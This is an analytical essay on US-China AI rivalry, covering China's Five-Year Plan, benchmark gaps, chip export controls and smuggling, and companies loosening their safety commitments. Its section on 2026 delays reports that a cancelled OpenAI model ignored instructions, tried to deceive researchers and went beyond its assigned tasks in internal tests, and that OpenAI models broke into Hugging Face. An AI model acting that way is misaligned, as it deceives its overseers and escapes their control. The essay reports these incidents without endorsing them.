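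China's legislature approved a new Five-Year Plan in March 2026. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American economic think tank, counted 52 mentions of AI in it, compared with six in the 2021 plan. The government wants more computing power, better data and wide use of AI in industry and public services. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* concludes that Beijing is prioritising broad deployment over an exclusive focus on the frontier. On the military side, Janes, a defence publisher, reports an emphasis on AI and autonomous systems for what China calls "intelligentised" warfare.

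In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati sees "a lot of hype" in the plan and warns that embracing AI so completely does not guarantee success. Sun expressed a similar doubt to DigiChina, saying that subsidies can get companies to do what the state wants but also spread the damage if the state has bet on the wrong technology.

The mood in Beijing seems to have changed. Meicen Sun, a researcher quoted in MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), says that five years earlier Chinese science officials were mainly worried about falling too far behind the United States. Chorzempa thinks the Chinese plan now has a lot in common with the American AI Action Plan. Both governments treat AI as crucial to strategic competition, want to speed up its development and spread, and support open models despite the risks. The biggest difference he sees is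 that Washington wants to remove obstacles for companies, while Beijing wants to directly build up the supply of chips, data and computing power.

So China is certainly competing, and it wants to win at some things. The remaining, narrower question is whether it is racing to build superintelligence.

### Does Beijing want superintelligence?

The main evidence on AGI in the Five-Year Plan is one phrase about "exploring pathways towards general AI". Trivium China calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, told DigiChina that the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, translates as "general-purpose" AI. The term describes a tool with many uses, whereas American definitions of AGI usually compare a machine with a human mind.

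Readers of the forum LessWrong had the same argument under the heading *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*. One objected that the term had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and did not imply AI that could outperform humans at everything. Another replied that a Five-Year Plan matters more than the 2017 plan because its priorities usually affect who gets promoted.

Even if the phrase does mean AGI, the government only wants to explore it, and has set no date or measurable target. Costigan also points out that the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for the year, didn't mention AGI. She takes this to mean that Beijing sees AGI as worth pursuing but not urgent.

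Some Chinese companies are much bolder. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has said publicly that he wants to create AGI. Alibaba's CEO, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to reach superintelligence, then said in September 2026 that machine thinking could one day be 1,000 times greater than human thinking, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026).

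Alibaba is also spending enough to make the ambition believable. Chan reports that it plans to train a model with 5 to 10 trillion parameters (roughly, weights), compared with 2.4 trillion in its current best. It expects to have more than 20 gigawatts of computing by 2032. That is a huge amount, but the build-up is not especially fast by American standards, since Elon Musk's SpaceX is aiming for more than 10 gigawatts in 2027. Alibaba says it needs the capacity because demand from its cloud customers is growing exponentially, so the data centres would make sense even without Wu's goal of superintelligence.

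These statements show that Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's claim about a race between American companies is now too narrow, because some Chinese companies want the same thing. But these companies' ambitions are not necessarily the state's. Sun says the Chinese government is "not directing firms to build specific models" but makes it profitable for them to do what it wants. The government has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products in its purchasing, and energy subsidies have reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese chips.

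Those incentives reward applications and self-reliance. Chinese leaders have put pressure on AI laboratories to use domestic hardware, according to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026). This is some of the best evidence against a sprint, because a government that believed the next two years would decide everything would let its best developers train on the fastest chips they could get, wherever those came from. Beijing seems willing to accept slower progress now in return for a secure supply of chips later, though it may want that supply for a sprint in the 2030s.

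According to CAICT, the part of the industry that covers models and frameworks grew by 189% in 2025, while foundations grew by 59% and applications by only 22%. Money is therefore moving towards models faster than the official emphasis on applications suggests. But models started from a very small base, and sales growth doesn't show what the state is trying to build.

The public evidence suggests that China is racing to adopt AI and to do without American technology, and that Chinese companies are competing commercially to build better models. It does not support the claim that the Chinese state is rushing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion but limit it to what China says and does "in public". A secret programme could exist. If it needed the enormous data centres that Katzke and Futerman describe, it would be hard to hide for long, though easier inside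 a company that already had them.

### What a Chinese sprint would look like

Some developments would be good evidence that this had changed:

- The state takes scarce chips away from other users and gives them to one or two developers. So far it has tried to make computing cheaper for small companies as well. The national computing network could make such a transfer easier, however.
- AGI gets a deadline, a budget and an agency in charge, or a place in the annual work report.
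- Beijing stops pressing its leading laboratories to use domestic chips and helps them get the best foreign ones by any means.
- The best Chinese developers stop publishing their weights and research. This would be weaker evidence, because a company might do it simply to make more money. Reported warnings to leading AI figures not to travel to the United States are a small step towards secrecy.
- The government builds very large computing clusters and reserves them for training a single frontier model.

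The last of these needs the closest watching. In the Five-Year Plan, the government promises only feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" clusters, but its work report of the same month includes new projects to build them, according to Xinhua. Such clusters could train a frontier model or serve hundreds of millions of users, and the two uses look much alike from the outside. Knowing how the operators divide the chips between training and everyday use would therefore be more informative than knowing the size of the building.

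These signs might not give Washington much warning. Schaefer notes that AI agents had become popular only a few months before the Five-Year Plan, yet the government included them. If Chinese leaders became convinced that superintelligence was close and decisive, they could probably change their priorities just as quickly, although they would still be limited to the chips they had.

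## How far ahead the United States is, and whether chip controls keep it there

If China's leaders decided to sprint, they would start behind the United States and with far fewer chips. Most 2026 estimates put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones, judging by public release dates.

### Measuring the gap

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds how long ago an American model first reached the best Chinese model's score. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes a similar comparison using its own tests, and it downloads the Chinese models' weights and runs them on its own servers. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI also turned off some of the American models' safeguards so that refusals would not lower their scores.

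Two other estimates cover only cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. One comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The other comes from a cyber version of Epoch AI's index, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
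| Epoch AI, early 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |

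The comparisons with open-weight models are a fair guide to China's position, because the strongest open-weight models of 2026 were Chinese. But they would miss a better Chinese model that its developer kept closed.

Some headlines suggest a much smaller lead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the day after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which had beaten the top Anthropic and OpenAI models in a coding test. Moonshot published its own results on 35 benchmarks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted K3 ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12.

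The British and American institutes then tested K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it "significantly below" the newest American models. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that it was about six months behind overall, and at least four. He also thought its benchmark scores probably overstated its performance in practice.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how much depends on the choice of test:

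| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions, public | 91% | 96% | 93% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software, public | 75% | 81% | 90% |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language, private | 42% | 78% | 80% |

All three models get close to full marks on the science questions, so that test can no longer separate them. Public tests also leak into training data, and developers can practise for them. GLM-5.2 gets about half the American score on PortBench, whose tasks nobody outside CAISI has seen. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. That is only one benchmark, but Mantell and Stewart report a similar result on real work. Epoch AI's researchers gave six models 11 tasks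 from their own jobs, and the open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

Percentage gaps are the least useful measure of the American lead. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at around 3%, and The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports a Bloomberg estimate from July. Futurism reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found the top American model 2.7% ahead in March on Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The best models score around 1,500 on Arena, so 2.7% is about 40 points, which means voters prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The percentage means very little because Arena's scale has no natural zero.

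All these estimates also leave out models that companies have finished but not released. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example. Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 and scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out in February, so the gap looked like less than two months. But Anthropic was already running Mythos internally in February, and the post puts the true gap at about six months. If American companies test their models for longer before release, the measurable lead will shrink even if the real lead doesn't.

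### Compute and money

The gap in compute is much wider. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that China had roughly 9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. The gap in money is similar. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. Stanford figures cited in Futurism put private investment in AI in 2025 at $258.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, but exclude government money.

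Surprisingly, such a large advantage gives the United States a lead of only a few months. Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model from November 2025, scored 145 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5, released three months earlier. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, Kimi's developer, Moonshot, trained it with about a sixteenth of the compute used for GPT-5. The lead is short partly because extra compute brings diminishing returns, and partly because a follower can use what the leader has already found out. Compute more directly affects how many copies of a model a country can run and how many experiments its researchers can try.

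### What seven months is worth

METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 that the length of software task AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures length by the time a skilled person would need, and counts a model as able to complete tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. If Chinese models follow the same curve seven months later, American models can handle tasks about 3.8 times as long (2^(7/3.6)). METR's highest figure for a public model was 27 hours, which is most of a working week. A model seven months behind would manage about seven hours, or roughly one working day.

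| Lead | Advantage in task length |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2 times |
| 7 months | 3.8 times |
| 12 months | 10 times |
| 24 months | About 100 times |

In early 2025 METR estimated the doubling time at about seven months. At that pace, a seven-month lead gave a twofold advantage, slightly less than a four-month lead gives now. Mowshowitz makes the same point about K3, writing that the gap is fewer months than before "but the months are denser now".

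Epoch AI's index suggests that the US lead has shrunk a good deal in time but very little in capability. At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about nine points above Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. In early 2026, Epoch AI found an average gap of eight points between closed and open-weight models, which it equated to only four months. The comparisons are not identical, since the second is between closed and open-weight models rather than American and Chinese ones.

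### How long a pause it could pay for

If American developers stopped improving their models and Chinese developers kept their present pace, a seven-month lead would last seven months. If the Americans continued at half speed, it would last 14 months, because they would lose half a month of lead every month.

A rival that learns from the leader will slow down when the leader does. Let *p* be the share of Chinese progress that depends on new American models, whether through published ideas, distillation or theft. If the Americans stop, Chinese progress falls to 1 − *p* of its old pace, and the lead lasts for

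lead ÷ (1 − *p*).

This gives the following lengths for a complete stop, in months:

| Lead | *p* = 0 | *p* = ¼ | *p* = ½ | *p* = ¾ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 | 5.3 | 8 | 16 |
| 7 months | 7 | 9.3 | 14 | 28 |
| 12 months | 12 | 16 | 24 | 48 |

Slowing to half speed instead of stopping doubles every figure. Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety work. A seven-month lead is too short for a complete stop of that length if China advances on its own, but long enough if half of China's progress comes from following America.

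Nobody has measured *p*. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, which would make *p* high. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), published by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, gives Chinese developers more credit, arguing that they innovate close to the frontier despite their shortage of compute because they publish their models and build on one another's work. A country with a small fraction of its rival's compute ought to fall further behind if it works alone, but China's lag has stayed steady. That makes a *p* of zero unlikely, though diminishing returns to compute could explain some of the steadiness.

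The table makes a pause look somewhat better than it would be. As Chinese models catch up, there is less left to copy, so *p* falls and the last months of the lead are lost faster than the first. The United States would also want to restart before the lead reached zero. The size of the lead is uncertain too. If Washington planned an eight-month pause and the true lead was four months, with China advancing independently, American models would be behind for the second half of the pause.

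The same arithmetic applies to a sprint. At *p* = ½, China would make up half of any extra ground the United States gained.

### How chip controls work

The United States tries to hold China back mainly by controlling chip exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, defines which chips count as advanced, mainly by their processing power. Exporting one to China requires a licence, which BIS can refuse. The controls also cover chips made abroad with American technology, including those that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes for Nvidia. Separate rules restrict the machines for making advanced chips. BIS also requires chip factories to presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless they can show otherwise, which makes it harder for Chinese designers to have their chips made abroad.

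Any limit on performance gives manufacturers a reason to design a chip just below it. Nvidia developed the H20 for China in this way, and the US government has since changed its mind about such chips several times:

- **October 2022:** BIS restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China.
- **October 2023:** It tightened the limits and extended them to more chips and countries.
- **January 2025:** In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips with new controls on some model weights. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.
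- **April 2025:** BIS required a licence for the H20, which stopped sales. By then China had imported almost $18 billion worth, according to Epoch AI.
- **July 2025:** The administration lifted the H20 restriction. China then restricted imports of the chip itself.
- **December 2025:** Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, to approved Chinese customers under licence.
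- **November 2026:** BIS restricted the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The November rule closes a large gap. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a Chinese company that could not legally buy a leading Nvidia chip could still rent time on one in another country. In one alleged case, which the Wall Street Journal uncovered and Fortune (2025) reported, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models in data centres there and take them home. BIS (2026) says the new rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the existing limits on shipping chips.

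The law firm Morrison Foerster summarises the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because buyers there might pass chips on to China, though many American-owned users are exempt. It formally withdrew most of the Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights.

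"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power. That threshold is equal to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Running at 40% of their rated speed, those chips could repeat the training of Kimi K2 Thinking in a little over five months, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the compute it took. They would need more than 50 years for a training run as large as Grok 4's. So the rule allows modest projects but not a frontier one. A Chinese company could still rent fewer chips at each of several unconnected data centres, which would be awkward for training one large model but good enough for experiments.

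### Smuggling

In *Diversion and resale*, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. That is about a third of China's total AI compute, and as much as xAI had at the time.

Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch added up the alleged cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases to reach 530,000. It also multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells, which gave 700,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from guessing how much smuggling goes undetected. At the top of the range, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

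The largest criminal case concerns the American server maker Supermicro. Prosecutors accuse one of its founders, Yih-Shyan Liaw, of running a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia, according to Fortune (2026). He has pleaded not guilty. Epoch AI notes that the indictment traces only $510 million worth of the servers to China. Smaller cases are more typical, such as one in which prosecutors said a scheme had shipped 400 older Nvidia chips.

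Trade figures also suggest smuggling, though they do not prove it. In the fifteen months to June 2025, China reported $3.8 billion worth of servers arriving from Malaysia, at prices typical of AI servers, while Malaysia reported sending only $0.6 billion worth, as Stewart notes. The research group C4ADS (2026) could document only 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million in total. If smuggled chips account for most of the $3.2 billion gap, investigators can trace only a tiny part of the trade.

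The H20 episode suggests that tighter limits also increase the reward for smuggling. The Financial Times found that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips in the roughly three months when the H20 was off the market. Nvidia's newer B200, which was already banned, was the most sought-after chip.

### Have the controls worked?

Chip controls have at least partly succeeded in limiting China's compute. China has a large AI industry and plenty of electricity, so it would surely own more than 9% of the world's AI compute if its companies could buy chips freely.

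There is much less sign that the controls have affected the US lead in models. Four years after the first controls, Chinese models trail by no more than their average lag since 2023, and perhaps by less. The controls may still have kept China from catching up, but nobody can observe what would have happened without them. They may also work slowly, because a chip shortage takes time to limit the experiments companies can run, and China has been able to rent, smuggle and stockpile chips in the meantime. DW reports that Chinese companies also responded by concentrating on open models built on "good enough" technology. Scarcity may have made them better at saving compute.

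Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, describes two versions of 2028. In one, democracies have a commanding lead because they restricted China's access to compute and stopped distillation. In the other, China competes close to the frontier. Anthropic also argues that a large lead would make it easier to engage Chinese experts on safety. On this view, the controls serve caution because they slow China down, which faster development in the United States cannot do.

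Opponents argue that the controls push China to build its own chips, which will eventually leave Washington with nothing to withhold, and that they damage relations in the meantime. China's conduct in 2025 and 2026 is consistent with the first claim. When Washington allowed H20 sales again, Beijing kept the chip out, and Chinese orders for the H200 were also weak. Alibaba and Huawei now supply their own AI chips. This weakens Nvidia's argument that selling to China keeps it dependent on American technology, because Beijing can refuse to buy if it wants independence.

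But China wanted its own chips long before 2022. Its Made in China 2025 plan set targets for domestic components in 2015. China also has reasons for wanting its own chips that have little to do with AI. According to Stewart, its economy is 2.7 times as exposed as America's to disruptions in the supply of semiconductors of all kinds. The controls have probably sped up a policy that Beijing would have followed anyway. China's new Five-Year Plan still calls for "extraordinary measures" on chips, which suggests the effort has a long way to go.

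There is little evidence so far that chip controls undermine cooperation. The main chip controls were in force when the two governments agreed on AI talks and an incident channel in 2026, and the November rule did not stop Trump and Xi from meeting in Shenzhen that month. But exchanging warnings about accidents is much easier than agreeing to limit frontier models. China would have little reason to accept a limit on models if the United States kept a large advantage in compute and could pull ahead again as soon as the agreement ended.

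Washington's reversals on chip sales have probably hurt it in two ways. The H20 sales gave China the equivalent of 220,000 H100 chips, a third of Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling, and the sudden ban then reminded Beijing why it should not rely on American suppliers. Consistently allowing or consistently banning the sales would have avoided one of these harms.

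## Whether rivalry makes developers less careful

In the race models, developers who fear a disaster still cut their precautions, because a rival might otherwise win. Supporters of speed worry that precautions would make the United States lose its lead. The decisions companies and governments have made since early 2025 are enough to test both claims, at least roughly.

### Four decisions to loosen safeguards

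| Date | Decision | Rival given as the reason |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump repeals Biden's order on AI | None in the order that followed; China in a later defence by David Sacks |
| April 2025 | OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards | Any other frontier developer |
| May 2025 | The House votes to block state AI laws for ten years | China |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its commitment to pause on its own | Other AI developers |

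Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day in office. Three days later, his *Executive Order 14179* (2025) directed agencies to find and undo anything they had done under Biden's order that got in the way of "global AI dominance". The new order did not mention China. Sacks did a week after the repeal, writing that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", as Transformer reports. He pointed to DeepSeek's R1, but DeepSeek released it on the day of the repeal, so it can hardly have prompted the decision.

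China was much more prominent in the campaign against state laws. Supporters of the ten-year ban warned that America would lose the race without it, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" rather than burden developers with European-style rules. Google asked Washington to override state laws on frontier models, and OpenAI warned that such laws could undermine national security. The ban did not become law, but the campaign continued. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". These companies would probably prefer one federal rule to fifty state ones even without Chinese competition.

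OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, say publicly that it is making an adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests for whether a model could spread disinformation.

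The clause makes some sense for misuse, because if anyone can download a model that helps hackers, withholding a similar one protects few people. It makes much less sense for loss of control, because each additional system that its makers can't control is a new danger. OpenAI did not mention China, but Chinese open-weight models are obvious candidates to trigger the clause, since users can remove their safeguards. The best of them trail American models by roughly four to seven months on cyber skills, so OpenAI could relax its standards a few months after reaching a dangerous capability.

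### What Anthropic gave up

In 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a framework of this kind, and it committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In the 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

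Competition was only part of the explanation. In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) said that its tests had proved ambiguous. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low, but longer studies haven't shown that the risk is high either. It also thought that one company might be unable to meet the strictest standards alone. Finally, it complained that government had moved towards "prioritizing AI competitiveness and economic growth". Rivalry with China is part of that shift, though the company did not mention it.

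The old commitment was weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it always had an escape clause. In the first version, this covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic later broadened it, so that the company could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones. The new policy leaves existing safeguards in place but changes the default for future models. Anthropic now promises weaker safeguards for them, which it will strengthen if others are careful or if it has a clear lead. Previously, it promised strong safeguards that it could relax if others were careless.

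Williams and Freund think the loss of Anthropic's public promise to pause makes the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking the promise would have damaged its reputation. But they also think the promise gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, since admitting it could have forced a pause. They ended up more positive about the change than they began, mainly because Anthropic now has to publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models, including some models it uses only internally.

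Anthropic will still delay a very capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build anything similar, it will delay only until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it promises to be at least as careful as they are. Anthropic kept a list of commitments related to competitors in the July 2026 version.

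Because of the second condition, Chinese safety practice can affect an American company's decisions. If a Chinese developer came close to such a model and published no convincing evidence of safety, Anthropic would no longer have to delay to match its careful American competitors.

### How lighter rules could weaken both countries

The law professor Gilad Abiri, who teaches at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that giving up safety rules to gain speed defeats its own purpose. It makes a country safer only if three things are true:

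- The extra speed produces a lasting lead.
- The rules were slowing developers down enough to matter.
- Being first brings more security than a hasty release takes away.

Abiri thinks all three are false. If the United States drops a safety rule to move faster, Chinese developers have similar capabilities within months. If Beijing also loosens its rules to keep up, neither country has gained much on the other. But a poorly guarded model is dangerous to both countries, whichever one built it, so both now face more capable hackers, more people who could make a biological weapon, and more systems that their makers may not be able to control.

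His evidence for a short lead includes the falling percentage gap on Arena, which means very little, but better measures also put the lead at only months. The best objection is to his third point. As Bessent argues, even a short lead could protect the United States if defenders get the stronger model first. But that benefit depends on careful release. Anthropic would have wasted much of the advantage by putting Claude Mythos Preview on general sale as quickly as possible instead of giving it to selected partners first.

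Abiri also finds signs of softer regulation in China. Before issuing its 2023 rules on generative AI, Beijing removed a general licensing requirement and an unrealistic demand for accuracy. It kept security assessments, algorithm filings and political controls on content. Angela Zhang, the law professor who describes Chinese regulation as "trigger-based", thinks this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

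This doesn't show that each country deregulated because the other did. Beijing softened its draft in July 2023, three months before Biden issued the order that Trump later repealed. Abiri himself notes that outsiders have to infer China's motives from public statements and changes in the rules, because its internal debates are closed.

### Delays and interventions in 2026

OpenAI then slowed the release of its next model, Astra, a step that the simplest version of the race argument would not predict. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model, the higher of its two danger levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling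 risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks.

Anthropic, OpenAI's main American competitor, insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But OpenAI said days later that it was pausing some model work. It made this decision despite a strong commercial reason not to fall behind, since investors expected both companies to go public. OpenAI also began to monitor Astra for risky actions whenever the model worked as an agent, including in training and testing.

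After a short delay, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level and said that the company had significantly strengthened its protections. If Chinese open-weight models stay as far behind on cyber skills as they are now, one of them could reach the same level between January and April 2027. OpenAI would then have to decide whether to use its 2025 clause.

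Later that month OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, confirming that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to release it in October. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers waited perhaps a month longer for an improvement.

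This case is weaker evidence of self-sacrifice than it looks. A model that ignores instructions is also a bad product, and OpenAI had already released three new models that month. The evidence would be stronger if a company held back a model that worked well and was in high demand.

The Trump administration also became more willing to intervene, though it still talked about winning. In June 2026 Trump called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice,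 although Trump's order disclaims any licensing requirement.

It is hard to know how much safety the framework adds because, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to The Information. A secret review might catch a dangerous model, but outsiders can't check whether officials apply the same standard to every company.

On 29 September, companies signed a voluntary White House accord with Trump, about two weeks after he had called a strong president the only guardrail AI needs. The first deadlines followed in December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors will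 be useful only if they can see unreleased models and publish unwelcome findings.

In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, some members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The immediate reason for most of this caution was something American models had done or could do. China had not become less of a competitor, since its best models were, by Epoch AI's estimates, no further behind in 2026 than in previous years.

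### What safety measures cost

The best-known estimate of the cost of safety rules comes from Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten. He considered rules like those in recent state bills, which require large developers to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test for catastrophic dangers and report what they find. He estimated that two organisations already running similar tests, METR and Apollo Research, spend roughly $5 million and $15 million a year respectively. He assumed testing would cost a company like OpenAI $25 million and compared that with a guess of $25 billion to $75 billion for training GPT-6, so testing would add at most a thousandth to the cost of training.

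People at AI companies told Alexander that complexity, staff time and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and estimated the total at about 1% of training costs. He added another 1% for outside audits and checking where chips are. Together, these costs would reduce a tenfold advantage in compute to about 9.8-fold.

The thousandth depends heavily on that enormous training bill. Set against the $490 million that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, the same $25 million would be about 5%. But even much higher costs would not use up the American lead. Alexander thinks a tenfold compute advantage is worth one to two years. If so, rules that multiply training costs by *k* cost the United States log₁₀(*k*) times 12 to 24 months:

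| Added to training costs | Compute advantage left | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
| 10% | 9.1 times | 2 to 4 weeks |
| 100% | 5 times | 4 to 7 months |

Safety rules would therefore have to roughly double the cost of training before they erased most of the United States' present lead. The table probably overstates the loss, since America has about ten times China's compute but a shorter lead than Alexander's estimate of one to two years. He also points out that selling advanced chips freely to China could cut the American compute advantage to about twofold, which would reduce the lead far more than any safety bill under discussion.

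Alexander is more concerned about rules for the organisations that use AI. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 requires schools, hospitals and businesses that make decisions with AI to assess every year whether it discriminates. Such rules could discourage small organisations from using AI, and China's greatest strength is in applying AI. Someone who wants to beat China therefore has more reason to object to these rules than to safety tests for developers such as OpenAI.

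Anthropic's experience is useful because the company has put stricter safeguards into practice. It introduced them against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025 and reported "reasonable costs to the operation of the company". But it warned that one company might be unable to achieve some higher levels of protection alone. Its experience so far does not guarantee that the costs of strong protection against more dangerous models will also be reasonable.

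### Delaying a release or stopping the work

Lost time is harder to recover than lost money. METR currently estimates that the length of task a model can complete doubles every 3.6 months, so a month's delay means forgoing an increase of about a fifth. But the effect of a delay depends on what the company stops doing. If officials spend 30 days examining a finished model while its developers work on the next one, customers wait a month but research continues. If every new model goes through the same review, the US lead in released models shrinks by one month in total, because the delays don't accumulate. Pausing training shrinks the US lead in development itself, though by less if Chinese developers depend on copying American models.

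Abiri argues that well-designed rules can even save time. A British scheme that let financial companies test new products under supervision cut the average approval time by 40%. After the US Congress set up and funded clearer procedures in 1992, the median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. He accepts that bad rules are costly, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act, which added more than $50 billion a year to American banks' costs.

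These comparisons show that the design of a rule matters, but they don't show how fast AI regulation could be. A review of 9.9 months, as for drugs, would take longer than the entire lead of a country that is four to eight months ahead. AI regulators would need to finish in weeks, which would require enough skilled staff and tests agreed in advance. Developers also update their models far more often than drug companies change their drugs, so regulators would have to decide which updates need a new review.

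### Chinese developers and Chinese rules

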